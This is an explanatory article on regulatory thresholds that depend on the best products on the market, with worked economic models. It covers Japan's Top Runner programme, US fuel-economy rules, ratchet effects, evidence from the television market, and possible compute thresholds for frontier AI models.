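# Regulatory thresholds tied to the best products on the market, and how firms respond: appliances, cars and frontier AI

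## How a regulatory threshold can depend on what firms sell

A regulatory threshold is a level, written into a rule, at which the legal treatment of a product or firm changes. A refrigerator that uses more electricity than the limit allows cannot be sold. A livestock farm below a certain size is exempt from some federal rules that apply to larger farms. Regulators often base thresholds on what firms already sell. Japan, for example, derives its fuel-economy standards from the most efficient cars on its market. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) policy have studied similar rules, in which the threshold for legal duties would rise as the largest AI models grow.

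Basing a threshold on products already on sale helps ensure that the required performance is achievable. It also gives firms some influence over the rule, because a firm that changes its products may change the limit it faces later. Economists have studied the consequences for cars and appliances. Whether AI developers would respond as car makers do is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the rule measures and who can affect the measurement.

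### Fixed limits and limits taken from the market

A *fixed threshold* stays the same until someone amends it. Until about 2011, the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards required each maker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg), regardless of what its competitors sold. A fixed threshold can still become laxer or stricter in effect as conditions change. The American Gas Guzzler Tax, a charge on cars with low fuel economy, reached its full rates in 1991 with no adjustment for inflation, and Sallee and Slemrod (2010) point out in *Car Notches* that its real value has fallen since.

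A *market-indexed standard* is a threshold based on the products on sale, such as the most efficient model. The threshold can be tied to those products by a formula, by a review, or through a second product attribute.

The most direct way is to set the threshold with a formula based on the best product on the market. According to Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Japanese officials divide cars into weight classes, find the car with the highest fuel economy in each class (excluding alternative power trains), and set the new standard some percentage above it. The method is part of the country's Top Runner programme, which also covers televisions. In an invented example, the best car in a class does 20 kilometres per litre and officials add 5%, so the target is 21. If that car's maker had already released a version that did 22, the target would be 23.1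 for every maker in the class, including that one.

Review ties a threshold to the market more loosely than a formula does. The regulator picks a number, then later looks at the market and decides whether to change it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how laws pick out the most advanced AI, the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers. It made those revisions under pressure from events, whereas a scheduled review sets the time for reconsidering the number in advance. An official conducting a review can discount a product that looks like an attempt to sway the outcome.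 A formula doesn't allow that judgement, but firms can predict its result.

The remaining route runs through an *attribute-based standard*, meaning one whose strictness depends on a second feature of the product, such as a car's weight. Ito and Sallee write the general form as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is the thing the regulator cares about (fuel economy), a is the second attribute (weight, or the area between the wheels), σ(a) is a function that falls as a rises, and κ is a constant. A maker can comply by raising e. It can also raise a, which lowers the target. In that case the maker leaves the rule as it is for everyone else and moves its own car to an easier part of it. Existing products have a say in the curve as well, because American and Japanese officials fit its slope to the relation between size and fuel economy that they observe in cars. There is a respectable reason for all this.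 A flat standard would demand a much larger improvement from a big saloon than from a small one, and a sloping target brings their compliance costs closer together, at the price of a standing incentive to build bigger cars.

### Moving the next standard

If a future limit depends on today's products, a firm may choose what to sell partly to influence that limit. *Ratcheting down* means holding back product quality so that the next standard will be looser. *Ratcheting up* means releasing a better product than would otherwise be profitable so that the next standard will be tighter for rivals. Ratcheting up is a form of *raising rivals' costs*, in which a firm gains from a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than it burdens the firm.

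Puller (2006), *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives examples of both. Critics accused car makers of suppressing fuel-cell technology to discourage electric-vehicle rules, which would be ratcheting down. By contrast, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter refrigerator regulation. Chrysler favoured a higher fuel-economy standard in the 1980s, after dropping much of its large-car range, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed the 27.5 mpg standard.

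These stories illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it. The fuel-cell accusation came from advocates of regulation, and the remark that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon came from a vice-president of its competitor Maytag. Chrysler's interests changed for commercial reasons, and its politics followed. A firm that already makes efficient refrigerators will like a strict rule whether or not it designed them with the rule in mind.

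### Rules about quality and rules about who is covered

The examples so far have mostly been *performance requirements*, which set how good a product must be. A *coverage threshold* determines which products or firms have duties at all. Many American laws exempt small firms, including, according to Ito and Sallee, parts of the Clean Air Act and the Affordable Care Act. The evidence on whether firms adjust their size to avoid regulation is mixed. A 2011 study by Sneeringer and Key, which Ito and Sallee cite, found that some livestock operations shrank to stay under a size limit. Becker and Henderson's 2000 study of air-pollution rules found that firms moved to unregulated counties but found no sign that they manipulated their size.

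A firm under a performance requirement must meet it, whereas a firm near a coverage threshold gains by staying below it. The two rules also affect rivals in opposite ways when the leading product sets the level, which matters a great deal for AI. An improvement in that product makes a performance requirement harder for rivals to meet, but makes it easier for them to stay below a coverage threshold.

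*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) considers a rule that would cover every AI model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run to date. The largest run of 2023 in the paper's data, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the cut-off would have been 5 × 10²⁴. A competitor's model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered. If the leader then trained a model with ten times as much computation, the cut-off would rise to 5 × 10²⁵ and the competitor's model would no longer be covered, even though it had not changed.

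A leader's advance makes compliance harder for its rivals under a Japanese-style performance requirement, whereas under this coverage rule it frees some of them from coverage. A leader that wanted to burden its rivals would therefore release early under the performance requirement and hold back under the coverage rule. The leader itself would stay covered whether it released or held back, since the largest model is always within a factor of ten of itself. This prediction about incentives follows from the arithmetic of the rule and is not based on observed behavior by developers.

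### What a firm can do about a threshold

A firm's most obvious response is to change the characteristic that the rule measures. Sallee and Slemrod list small changes that can raise a car's fuel-economy rating late in the production cycle: lighter parts, low-friction lubricants, and underbody panels that smooth the airflow. Engines and body shapes are harder to adjust because makers settle them years before the official test.

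Firms can also time their decisions to influence regulation. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals known as CFCs, planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule. Puller reports that some analysts saw this as an attempt to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that had no substitute ready. Conversely, a firm could hold back a finished product until the regulator has surveyed the market.

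A firm can also comply by giving up something that the rule ignores. Whitefoot, Fowlie and Skerlos (2017) studied how car makers can trade acceleration for fuel economy, an option that regulators did not consider when they set the standards. Sometimes a firm changes the product's category. In an example that Sallee and Slemrod take from earlier work, Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back.

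When a rule applies to an average, compliance depends on the mix of products a firm sells. CAFE applies to the average fuel economy of a maker's whole fleet. Under the old flat standard of 27.5 mpg, a maker could comply by selling more small cars instead of improving its large ones. The newer CAFE targets are stricter for smaller cars, which removes much of that advantage. The mix can also matter within a single model. The Gas Guzzler rating averages test cars of different weights, so a maker could improve a model's rating by building fewer of the heavy version, though Sallee and Slemrod expect this to be an expensive way to gain a fraction of a mile per gallon.

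Finally, a firm can change what it tells the regulator. Car makers may rerun a fuel-economy test in the hope of a better result, but American regulations limit the benefit by requiring them to report and average all valid tests. AI developers have more opportunity to influence whether a rule applies to them, because they hold much of the relevant information. The final version of a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models whose training cost more than $100 million "as reasonably assessed by the developer". In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts. Participants generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold. The survey recorded expert opinion and did not examine company reports.

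### Notches, bunching and innocent clusters

A *notch* is a point at which a small change in a product causes a jump in what a rule requires or grants. Under the Gas Guzzler Tax, a drop in a car's rating from 14.5 to 14.4 mpg raised the tax on it from $4,500 to $5,400. Japan's weight classes also have notches, because a few extra kilograms can move a car into a class with a lower target, while adding more weight doesn't lower the target again until the car reaches the next boundary.

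If firms respond to the notch, products pile up just on its favourable side. Economists call this *bunching*, and Kleven (2016) reviews how methods for measuring it spread from tax research to regulation and other fields. An explainer on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes the basic approach. An analyst estimates how products would have been distributed if nobody had adjusted to the notch, then compares that estimate with the actual distribution. The result can be no more accurate than the estimate, which nobody can check directly.

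Sallee and Slemrod looked at 249 taxed car models from 1991 to 2009 whose ratings were right at a notch. They found 150 on the lower-tax side and 99 on the higher-tax side, compared with about 125 on each if the split had been even. Chance alone would put at least that many on the lower-tax side less than once in a thousand tries.

Products can cluster near a threshold by chance, or for other reasons that don't involve firms responding to it. The same engine may go into several models, so that one rating appears many times in the data. The number of cars might rise steadily across the range of ratings, so that each step has more than the one before. Engineering or testing might favour certain values. With market-indexed standards, products may also sit near the threshold because the regulator set it where the products already were.

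Sallee and Slemrod checked several of these possibilities. Allowing for the overall shape of the distribution barely changed the expected number, and dropping repeated engines left the broader pattern much the same. They also found no pile-up at the same decimal values among cars too efficient to owe the tax or among light trucks, which were exempt. Ito and Sallee had an even better test in Japan. When the government redrew the weight classes, the clusters of cars moved to the new boundaries, which would be unlikely if the clusters were an engineering coincidence.

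Even bunching this clear shows only that firms adjust to the current rule. A car just over a notch saves money under the existing schedule, whether or not regulators later revise it. Evidence of ratcheting is much harder to get, because it must concern products that a firm could have sold but did not, or that it sold earlier than profit alone would justify.

### Frontier models and the counting of operations

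A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven in May 2026, each from a different developer. Laws define and name the category differently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

Most of these laws rely on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would need a week to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds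 ten times higher.

Regulators count the operations used to train a model because the harm it might do is harder to measure. That harm depends partly on the model's capabilities, which have tended to rise with training compute. Behind this trend are what researchers call scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as compute increases. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but most capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the compute figure. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms.

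The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that it would once have caught. Work done after the main training run also complicates the count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this work can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They still recommend counting only the main run, partly because the later work usually added only about 1% to total compute in the cases they knew of in 2024. A recital in the EU's AI Act favours counting both. If a rule leaves out the later work, developers can put effort there without it counting towards the threshold, much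 as car makers can put effort into acceleration.

Experts disagree about how easily developers could exploit such gaps. Heim and Koessler consider compute relatively hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker and less risky model. Some of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues said compute thresholds could be gamed. But respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Heim and Koessler likewise want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding where to look. It would serve as a coverage threshold, and closer tests would decide what a developer must do.

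One such test is a *capability-indexed threshold*, which depends on what a model can do, either at a stated level or relative to other models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain such thresholds, and crossing one triggers stronger security and controls on release. An early version of the vetoed California bill also had one, which would have covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match the performance of a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Because the comparison was with models trained in 2024, later releases could not have changed the threshold.

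A *frontier-relative threshold* moves with the most advanced models, measured by capability or training compute. The simplest example is Kumar and Manning's rule, which sets the cut-off at a tenth of the largest training run. Their forecasts show why it might appeal to a regulator with limited staff. They expect between 103 and 306 models to have passed the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising each year. The relative rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year over the same period. The number stays steady because the cut-off follows the largest training run, and the developer that pays for that run decides its size.

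## Why the firm with the best product may hold it back

Economists first noticed that success can bring a harder target when they studied Soviet factories. If a factory met or exceeded its plan, planners raised its target for the following years, which weakened the manager's incentive to make an effort in the current period (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Using current performance to set future targets is known as the *ratchet principle*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described it as an almost universal feature of economic planning. The *ratchet effect* is the resulting underperformance, as firms give up some reward today to avoid a harder target tomorrow.

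A market-indexed standard applies the same principle to products. Soviet factory managers worried about their own next target, but a firm with the best product can usually meet the next standard easily, so its reason for holding back has more to do with its competitors.

### Hiding a productive factory

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) worked out when a factory would hide how productive it is. Their factory is either productive or unproductive, and only its managers know which. A planner pays it over two years, with a bonus for each unit of output, plus or minus a fixed sum. The planner sets new terms each year and can't promise to ignore what the first year reveals. Once a factory has shown that it is productive, the planner adjusts the fixed sum to take away all its surplus.

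In an invented example, making y units costs a productive factory y²/4 and an unproductive one y²/2, and the bonus is 1 per unit. The productive factory does best by making 2 units and the unproductive one by making 1. The planner deducts 0.5 from each, which leaves the unproductive factory with nothing and the productive one with 0.5. If the productive factory makes only 1 unit, it earns 0.25 this year. But the planner can't tell it from an unproductive factory, and if the terms stay the same, it can make 2 units next year and earn 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If it had made 2 units this year, it would have earned 0.5 this year and nothing next year.

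By hiding, this factory loses 0.25 now and gains 0.5 later. Throughout the paper, the factory's choice depends on this comparison, and in a middle range it hides only some of the time. A planner can discourage hiding by paying a higher bonus in the first year. With a bonus of 2, the productive factory would lose 1 by imitating the unproductive one, so hiding would no longer be worthwhile.

Freixas and colleagues point out that Weitzman had assumed a planner who commits in advance to a way of revising targets. In product regulation, a regulator bound by a formula like Japan's resembles Weitzman's planner, while officials who review a target every few years resemble the planner who can't commit. Commitment doesn't remove the incentive to hold back a product if the regulator has committed to raising the target after every success.

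Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which substantial ratchet effects appeared without labour-market competition and almost disappeared with it. This is less reassuring for product standards because a television maker can't choose a different regulator for the same market, as a worker can leave an employer who punishes good work.

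*The Ratchet Effect*, which used nine annual surveys of high-level managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance. Yet the managers perceived their new targets as less difficult, and the study rejected the ratchet effect for this group. An efficiency standard could likewise become easier to meet as it rises, if technology improves faster than the standard tightens.

### Two firms and a minimum taken from the leader

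*On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015) models Japan's Top Runner programme with two firms. Each sells one version of a household appliance, and one firm, the leader, always has the more efficient version. The model has two periods, each as long as the life of the appliance. There is no standard in period 1, but in period 2 neither firm may sell an appliance less efficient than the one the leader sold in period 1.

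Every household buys one appliance per period, comparing appliances on price plus energy costs. Households differ in the weight, α, they give to energy costs, and these weights are spread evenly between a and a + 1. A household with α below 1 is short-sighted and undercounts its energy bill, while one with α above 1 also cares about the environmental damage. The price of energy is w, and an appliance of efficiency e costs γe² to make, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

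In each period the firms choose their efficiency levels and then their prices. Once the prices are worked out, the profits depend only on the two efficiency levels, e_H for the leader and e_L for its rival:

leader's profit = (e_H − e_L) × [w(2 + a) − γ(e_H + e_L)]² / 9w

rival's profit = (e_H − e_L) × [w(1 − a) + γ(e_H + e_L)]² / 9w

Both firms' profits depend on the gap between their products. If the gap closed, households would buy the cheaper appliance, and the firms would undercut each other until neither made any profit. Each firm therefore wants its product to stay different from the other's.

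This example uses w = 1, γ = 1 and a = 0.75. Without a standard, the leader's best response to its rival is e_H = (2.75 + e_L)/3, and the rival's is e_L = (e_H − 0.25)/3. Both equations hold only when e_H = 1.00 and e_L = 0.25. Each firm then sells to half the households and earns 0.1875 per period.

In period 2, the standard requires every product to be at least as efficient as the one the leader sold in period 1. The rival would prefer to sell something less efficient, so it sells exactly the minimum. The leader then raises its own efficiency to keep a gap between the two products. If the leader had sold 1.00 in period 1, the rival would have to reach 1.00 in period 2. The leader would move up to 1.25, but the gap would be so small that its profit would fall to about 0.007.

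Lower efficiency in period 1 protects some of that profit. With these numbers, the leader lowers its efficiency to 0.625, where a little more would add as much to its profit in period 1 as it would take away in period 2. The rival, facing a less efficient competitor, also lowers its efficiency, from 0.25 to 0.125.

| | No standard, each period | With standard, period 1 | With standard, period 2 |
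|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rival's efficiency | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Leader's efficiency | 1.00 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Rival's market share | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Leader's market share | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rival's profit | 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.222 |
| Leader's profit | 0.188 | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| Average efficiency, weighted by sales | 0.625 | 0.458 | 0.792 |

Over the two periods, the average efficiency of the appliances sold is 0.625, the same as it would have been without the standard, because the gains in period 2 only offset the losses in period 1. The standard reduces each firm's total profit from 0.375 to about 0.278. The leader still loses less by holding back. If it had kept its efficiency at 1.00 in period 1 and its rival had stayed at 0.25, it would have earned only about 0.194 in total.

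The leader holds back because its product determines how good its rival's must become. The standard never restricts the leader directly, since the leader's appliance is above the minimum in period 2.

Welfare still rises in the model. Counting purchase prices and actual energy bills, households save about 0.309 over the two periods, while the firms together lose about 0.194. The net gain of about 0.115 must come from lower production costs, since total energy use hasn't changed and every household buys an appliance either way, so lower prices only move money from firms to households. Costs rise with the square of efficiency, so two fairly similar appliances cost less to make than one very basic and one very efficient model with the same average. Michaelis and Ziesemer attribute the improvement to tighter price competition, which explains why households gain at the firms' expense but not why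 there is a net gain.

In the example, average efficiency rises by 73% between the two periods, from 0.458 to 0.792, and a regulator could mistakenly attribute the whole increase to the standard. Amano (2016), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, warns that such short-term comparisons are likely to overstate the benefits of these standards.

Japanese makers met some targets, including those for fluorescent lighting, much earlier than required. Michaelis and Ziesemer see this as a sign that firms had held back their best products. The evidence is weak, because firms would also meet a target early if the technology improved faster than officials expected.

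### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that demand is inelastic, meaning that every household buys an appliance whatever it costs. In the example, the standard raises the price of the cheaper appliance from about 0.44 to 0.72 in period 2. Some real households would not buy one at the higher price. Michaelis and Ziesemer consider the assumption reasonable for refrigerators and heating but not for chest freezers or mobile air conditioners. If people can go without, total welfare might fall, although fewer appliances would also use less energy.

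The gains and losses cancel exactly only if a is also at least 0.5, which means that the average household gives energy costs a weight of 1 or more. With a = 0.75, the average weight is 1.25. Yet one of the paper's main reasons for efficiency standards is that people undercount their energy bills.

If households are short-sighted, the model's equations still give the leader an incentive to hold back, but they no longer support the finding that the standard saves no energy. With a = 0.25, the average weight is 0.75. The leader chooses an efficiency of 0.45 in period 1 instead of 0.75, and its rival sells the least efficient appliance the model allows. Even so, the standard raises average efficiency over the two periods from 0.375 to about 0.43.

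The firms in the model care as much about period 2 as about period 1, and a firm that cared less about the future would hold back less. The model also has no improvement in technology between the periods, and no new firm can enter with a better product. The leader can therefore keep a better appliance off the market without anyone else releasing one, which is hard to count on in a fast-moving industry.

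### When a tighter standard helps the leader

The model belongs to a wider literature on *minimum quality standards*, rules that ban the sale of goods below a certain quality. Much of it builds on a 1991 paper by Ronnen, who studied two firms facing a minimum that neither could influence. The weaker firm has to improve, and the stronger one improves too, to stay ahead. Their products end up closer in quality, so they compete harder on price. The stronger firm's profit falls, but the weaker firm's can rise, because the law commits it to a better product than it could credibly have promised on its own. Ronnen found that a well-chosen minimum can increase welfare. Later papers showed that this result depends on details such as whether quality raises the cost of every unit or only the cost of development.

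A firm can influence even a regulator who thinks carefully about welfare. Amano describes a 2000 paper by Lutz and colleagues in which the stronger firm commits to a quality level before the regulator sets the minimum quality standard. The regulator then chooses a weaker standard, both firms sell lower-quality goods, and the stronger firm's profit rises while welfare falls.

The theory of raising rivals' costs suggests why a firm might release its best product rather than hold it back. In 1983 Salop and Scheffman described how a firm can harm competitors by raising their costs, without cutting its own prices. A dominant firm that can influence a standard could do this by releasing a product that only it can make cheaply, which would push the standard up.

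In Michaelis and Ziesemer's example, the standard raises the rival's cost of making its appliance from about 0.06 without the standard to 0.39 in period 2. Yet the rival's profit in that period is higher than it would have been without the standard, and the leader's is lower. The rival has paid for something its customers want, and it now competes more closely with the leader.

This suggests that raising rivals' costs works best when customers won't pay more for what the rule requires. An efficient refrigerator saves a household money, but few people would choose a refrigerator because its coolant doesn't harm the ozone layer. DuPont's planned early exit from CFCs fits the strategy better because a rule against CFCs would have given its competitors little they could sell at a higher price.

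A standard can also help the leader by driving its rival out of the market. Amano extends Ronnen's model to two periods to examine this possibility. As in Michaelis and Ziesemer's model, the leader's product in period 1 sets the minimum for period 2. But people can choose not to buy, the two firms can have different costs, and technology improves between the periods.

If technology improves enough, the rival would match the leader's old product even without the standard, so the standard makes no difference. If the standard matters and both firms stay in the market, the leader always lowers its product's quality in period 1. It won't go below the quality the rival would have offered in period 2 without a standard, because a standard at that level already wouldn't constrain the rival. The larger the leader's cost advantage, the less it lowers quality. Under some conditions, it may instead choose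 a quality so high that the rival can't meet the minimum profitably and leaves the market.

Amano also argues that holding back is harder to sustain when many firms face the same standard, and that firms with a cost advantage may then prefer to raise it. This is plausible, but it goes further than the two-firm model. In that model, a cost advantage only weakens the leader's incentive to hold back, unless the leader can force its rival out. In a later version of the television study, Amano and Ohashi found that ratcheting down was widespread and that firms had no incentive to ratchet up.

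### Targets taken from other firms

If a firm holds back because good results would tighten its own target, the regulator could base that target on other firms' results instead. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed this for local monopolies, which otherwise have little reason to cut costs. The price each firm receives would depend on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

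Suppose two water companies each have costs of 10 per household, and each receives a price equal to the other's cost. If one reduces its cost to 8, it still receives 10 and keeps the difference. If its price had followed its own cost, it would have kept nothing. Once the other company makes the same saving, customers of both pay 8. Under this method, the regulator can also adjust for differences between firms that it can observe. Shleifer compares the method with how Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals based on patients' diagnoses.

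Regulators have considered yardstick competition as a remedy for the ratchet effect. Germany's network regulator planned to combine it with limits on the revenue of electricity networks. Brockmann (2007), in *The ratchet effect in a two lag setting*, explains the concern that a network operator might not minimise its costs if it expected the regulator to lower its revenue limit afterwards. According to *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, comparing firms can remove the ratchet effect completely when their private information is correlated. The regulator can then learn about one firm from another's results, so firms have less to gain by hiding information.

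The equivalent for a product standard is to base each firm's target on the best product made by any other firm. In the earlier example, the standard was set 5% above the best car, so a new version that did 22 kilometres per litre raised every maker's target to 23.1. Suppose the regulator instead excluded each maker's own cars, and the best car from another maker did 20. The maker of the new version would then have a target of 21, which its car already meets, and only its competitors would face 23.1. It could no longer keep its own target lower by withholding the better car.

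The remedy can fail if firms cooperate. If both water companies have cut their costs to 8 but still report 10, each receives 10 and keeps the difference as profit. Neither has much reason to correct its report, since that would lower only the other's price. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) studies two identical firms that face this situation repeatedly, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth.

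Product makers could reach a similar understanding to hold back their best designs, as the US government accused car makers of doing with pollution controls. New products are public, so each firm would know immediately if another broke the agreement. If there were only a few firms, they might not even need to discuss it. Cooperation is harder with more firms, because any one of them can release a better product and tighten the standard for the rest.

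Delays in the data can also bring back the ratchet effect, even when no firm's own costs directly enter its price. Regulators often have to use last year's figures, and Meya's *Dynamics of yardstick regulation* shows that a firm's behaviour can then affect its own future price indirectly. When one firm's costs are high this year, another firm gets a generous price next year. If that second firm then lets its own costs rise, the first firm gets a higher price later.

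Excluding each firm's own product when setting its minimum doesn't help much when one firm is clearly ahead, even if nobody cooperates and the data are current. In Michaelis and Ziesemer's model, the leader holds back to keep its rival's minimum low, not its own. If each firm's minimum were based on the other firm's product, the rival's would still depend on the leader's appliance, so the leader would have the same reason to hold back.

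When several firms are close together at the top, each has much less influence over the standard. If the best car does 22 kilometres per litre and another maker's does 21.8, withholding the first would barely change the standard for everyone else. If there is a single leader, a regulator could ignore its product and use the second-best firm's as the benchmark, so the leader would gain no influence by withholding it. But in the two-firm example, the benchmark would be the rival's own appliance, at around 0.25, and the standard would require little or no improvement from anyone.

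## Televisions under Japan's Top Runner programme

The two-firm models show why a leading firm might hold back a better product, but not whether any firm has done so. The most detailed study of that question covers televisions sold in Japan between 2008 and 2012. Officials were choosing an energy limit for 2012 based on the sets on sale, and manufacturers had been through the process twice before.

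### How officials choose a target

Japan started the Top Runner programme in 1998, when it strengthened its energy conservation law after the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The programme covered 11 kinds of product at first and 31 by 2015, including cars, refrigerators, vending machines and insulation. According to the government's guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), a new standard generally takes about a year and a half to prepare.

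A working group first sorts the products into groups, so that a small television doesn't set the limit for a large one. The 2012 television standard had 64 groups, based on screen size, resolution, picture speed and the number of extra functions, such as a built-in recorder. With the industry's help, the working group then measures the energy use of every model on the market. To set the limit, it starts from the most efficient model, adds an allowance for technical progress, and chooses a target year three to ten years ahead.

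Bigger screens need more power, so the limit rises with screen size. A full-HD set (one with at least 1,080 rows of pixels) of 32 inches or more, with a double-speed display and no extra functions, could use up to 6.6 × S − 111 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, where S is the screen size in inches. That allows 153 kWh for a 40-inch set. Each extra function raises the limit by 12 kWh.

A maker has to meet the target only on average across all the sets it ships in a group, weighted by how many of each model it ships. If a maker ships 900 sets that are 5% better than the target and 100 that reach only 70% of it, its average is 101.5% of the target, so it complies. This lets makers keep selling some inefficient models that customers want, and rewards them for selling more of the efficient ones. Penalties are mild. A maker that falls far short receives a recommendation, which the ministry can publish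 and then turn into an order.

The government argues that starting from the best product saves time because officials have a clear figure to work from. The guide contrasts this with the United States, where officials spend a long time weighing the economic effects of a minimum standard and negotiating with manufacturers.

Officials can still use their judgement to ignore a product that a maker probably sells below cost to improve its image, or one that uses a rare technology with an uncertain future. This makes ratcheting up harder, because a maker can't rely on an unprofitable product to raise the target. Officials have less protection against ratcheting down, since they can't measure a television that nobody sells. Their main defence is the allowance for progress, which they can increase if they suspect better products are coming.

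### A jump in early 2009

Amano and Ohashi studied retail sales of 854 television models from April 2008 to March 2012. Six Japanese makers, including Sharp, Toshiba, Panasonic and Sony, sold 97% of the sets. The standard took effect in April 2012, but Amano and Ohashi believe officials had settled it by around February 2009. Most people expected this third round of television standards to be the last, so makers had little reason to worry about how their new models might affect a fourth.

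To compare sets of different sizes, the study divides the energy a set may use under the 2012 target by the energy it actually uses. A set at 100% just meets the target, while one at 125% uses four-fifths of the energy allowed. The 2016 version of the study, by Amano alone, gives the best set released so far in each of five product groups:

| Product group | Best by January 2009 | Best by July 2009 | Share of sales below 120% in the six months before April 2012 |
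|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full HD, no extra functions | 102% | 132% | 10% |
| Full HD, one extra function | 100% | 103% | 6% |
| Full HD, two extra functions | 102% | 133% | 0% |
| Lower resolution, 19 to 32 inches | 104% | 107% | 48% |
| Lower resolution, 32 inches or more | 96% | 96% | 27% |

In two of the full-HD groups, the best set improved by about 30 percentage points within months of officials settling the standard. In the third, a set at 141% followed in September 2009. The lower-resolution sets barely changed. One would expect this if makers had been holding back their best full-HD designs until releasing them could no longer raise the standard.

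Amano's theory that a leader holds back less when its cost advantage is larger could explain the difference between the two kinds of set. Few suppliers could make full-HD panels, so TV makers' costs for full-HD sets were probably similar. In the first half of 2006, three companies made 32-inch full-HD panels, while seven made the lower-resolution version.

The cost estimates partly support this. The standard deviation across the six makers in the extra cost of making a set more efficient was about 11% of the average for full-HD sets and 55% for other sets. Fixed costs, which a maker pays to offer a model however many it sells, differed less clearly, with about the same overall spread for both kinds of set. The two markets also differed in price and number of makers. Full-HD sets without extra functions cost about $1,470 on average and came from five or six makers in a typical month, while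 the smaller lower-resolution sets cost about $460 and came from eleven. With only two kinds of set to compare, it is hard to attribute the difference to costs.

### Telling strategy from high costs

A television that never reached the shops may have been too expensive to offer, or its maker may have been holding it back. To distinguish between these explanations, Amano and Ohashi built a *structural model*, a set of equations describing how buyers and firms make decisions, and estimated its values from the data.

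They used prices and sales to estimate how much buyers value efficiency and other features. They then assumed that each maker charges its most profitable price, and worked back from the price of a set to the cost of producing one more. The fixed cost of offering a model is harder to observe, so they inferred it from which models the makers chose to offer. If a maker left out a model that would have earned an extra $3 million before fixed costs, the fixed cost was presumably at least $3 million.

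Before February 2009, though, releasing an unusually efficient model had another cost, because it would tighten the 2012 standard. Amano and Ohashi estimated this cost by simulating the market after April 2012 under different standards. The simulated makers take turns changing their product ranges until none can gain from another change.

For example, suppose a maker doesn't offer an efficient set in December 2008 that would have earned $3 million before fixed costs, but offers a similar set in June 2009 that earns only $1.5 million. The fixed cost was at most $1.5 million, or the June launch would have lost money, so the fixed cost alone doesn't explain why the maker didn't launch in December. If a December launch would also have reduced profits after 2012 by $2 million, waiting makes sense as long as the fixed cost was above $1 million.

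This reasoning works only if the fixed cost is similar in both months. Amano and Ohashi hold the main fixed-cost estimates constant from April 2008 to March 2010, a period that includes the key date. They also assume that some unexpected changes in fixed costs affect all makers in a group equally, so one maker's behaviour helps reveal another's costs.

### Who loses from a tighter standard

In the simulations, a stricter standard generally reduced makers' profits for both kinds of television. This gave them a reason to keep the standard loose in both markets, but they acted on it only in full HD, where every maker offered less efficient sets before the standard was settled than it would have if it had ignored the future. In the other market, a few efficient makers offered the best sets they could with or without the rule, because the immediate profits outweighed the later loss. One passage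 in the 2018 draft reverses the two markets, but its footnote and the sales data support the account given here. The footnote doesn't include a figure for how much efficiency the makers held back.

Amano and Ohashi then asked whether a tighter standard would reduce a maker's profit by restricting its own products or by changing what its rivals sold. They raised the standard from 100% to 110% in three simulations and recorded the average change in annual profit for the makers with the most efficient sets.

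| Who has to meet the stricter standard | Full HD | Lower resolution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every maker | −$6.42 million | −$19.06 million |
| Only the leading maker itself | −$6.37 million | −$18.84 million |
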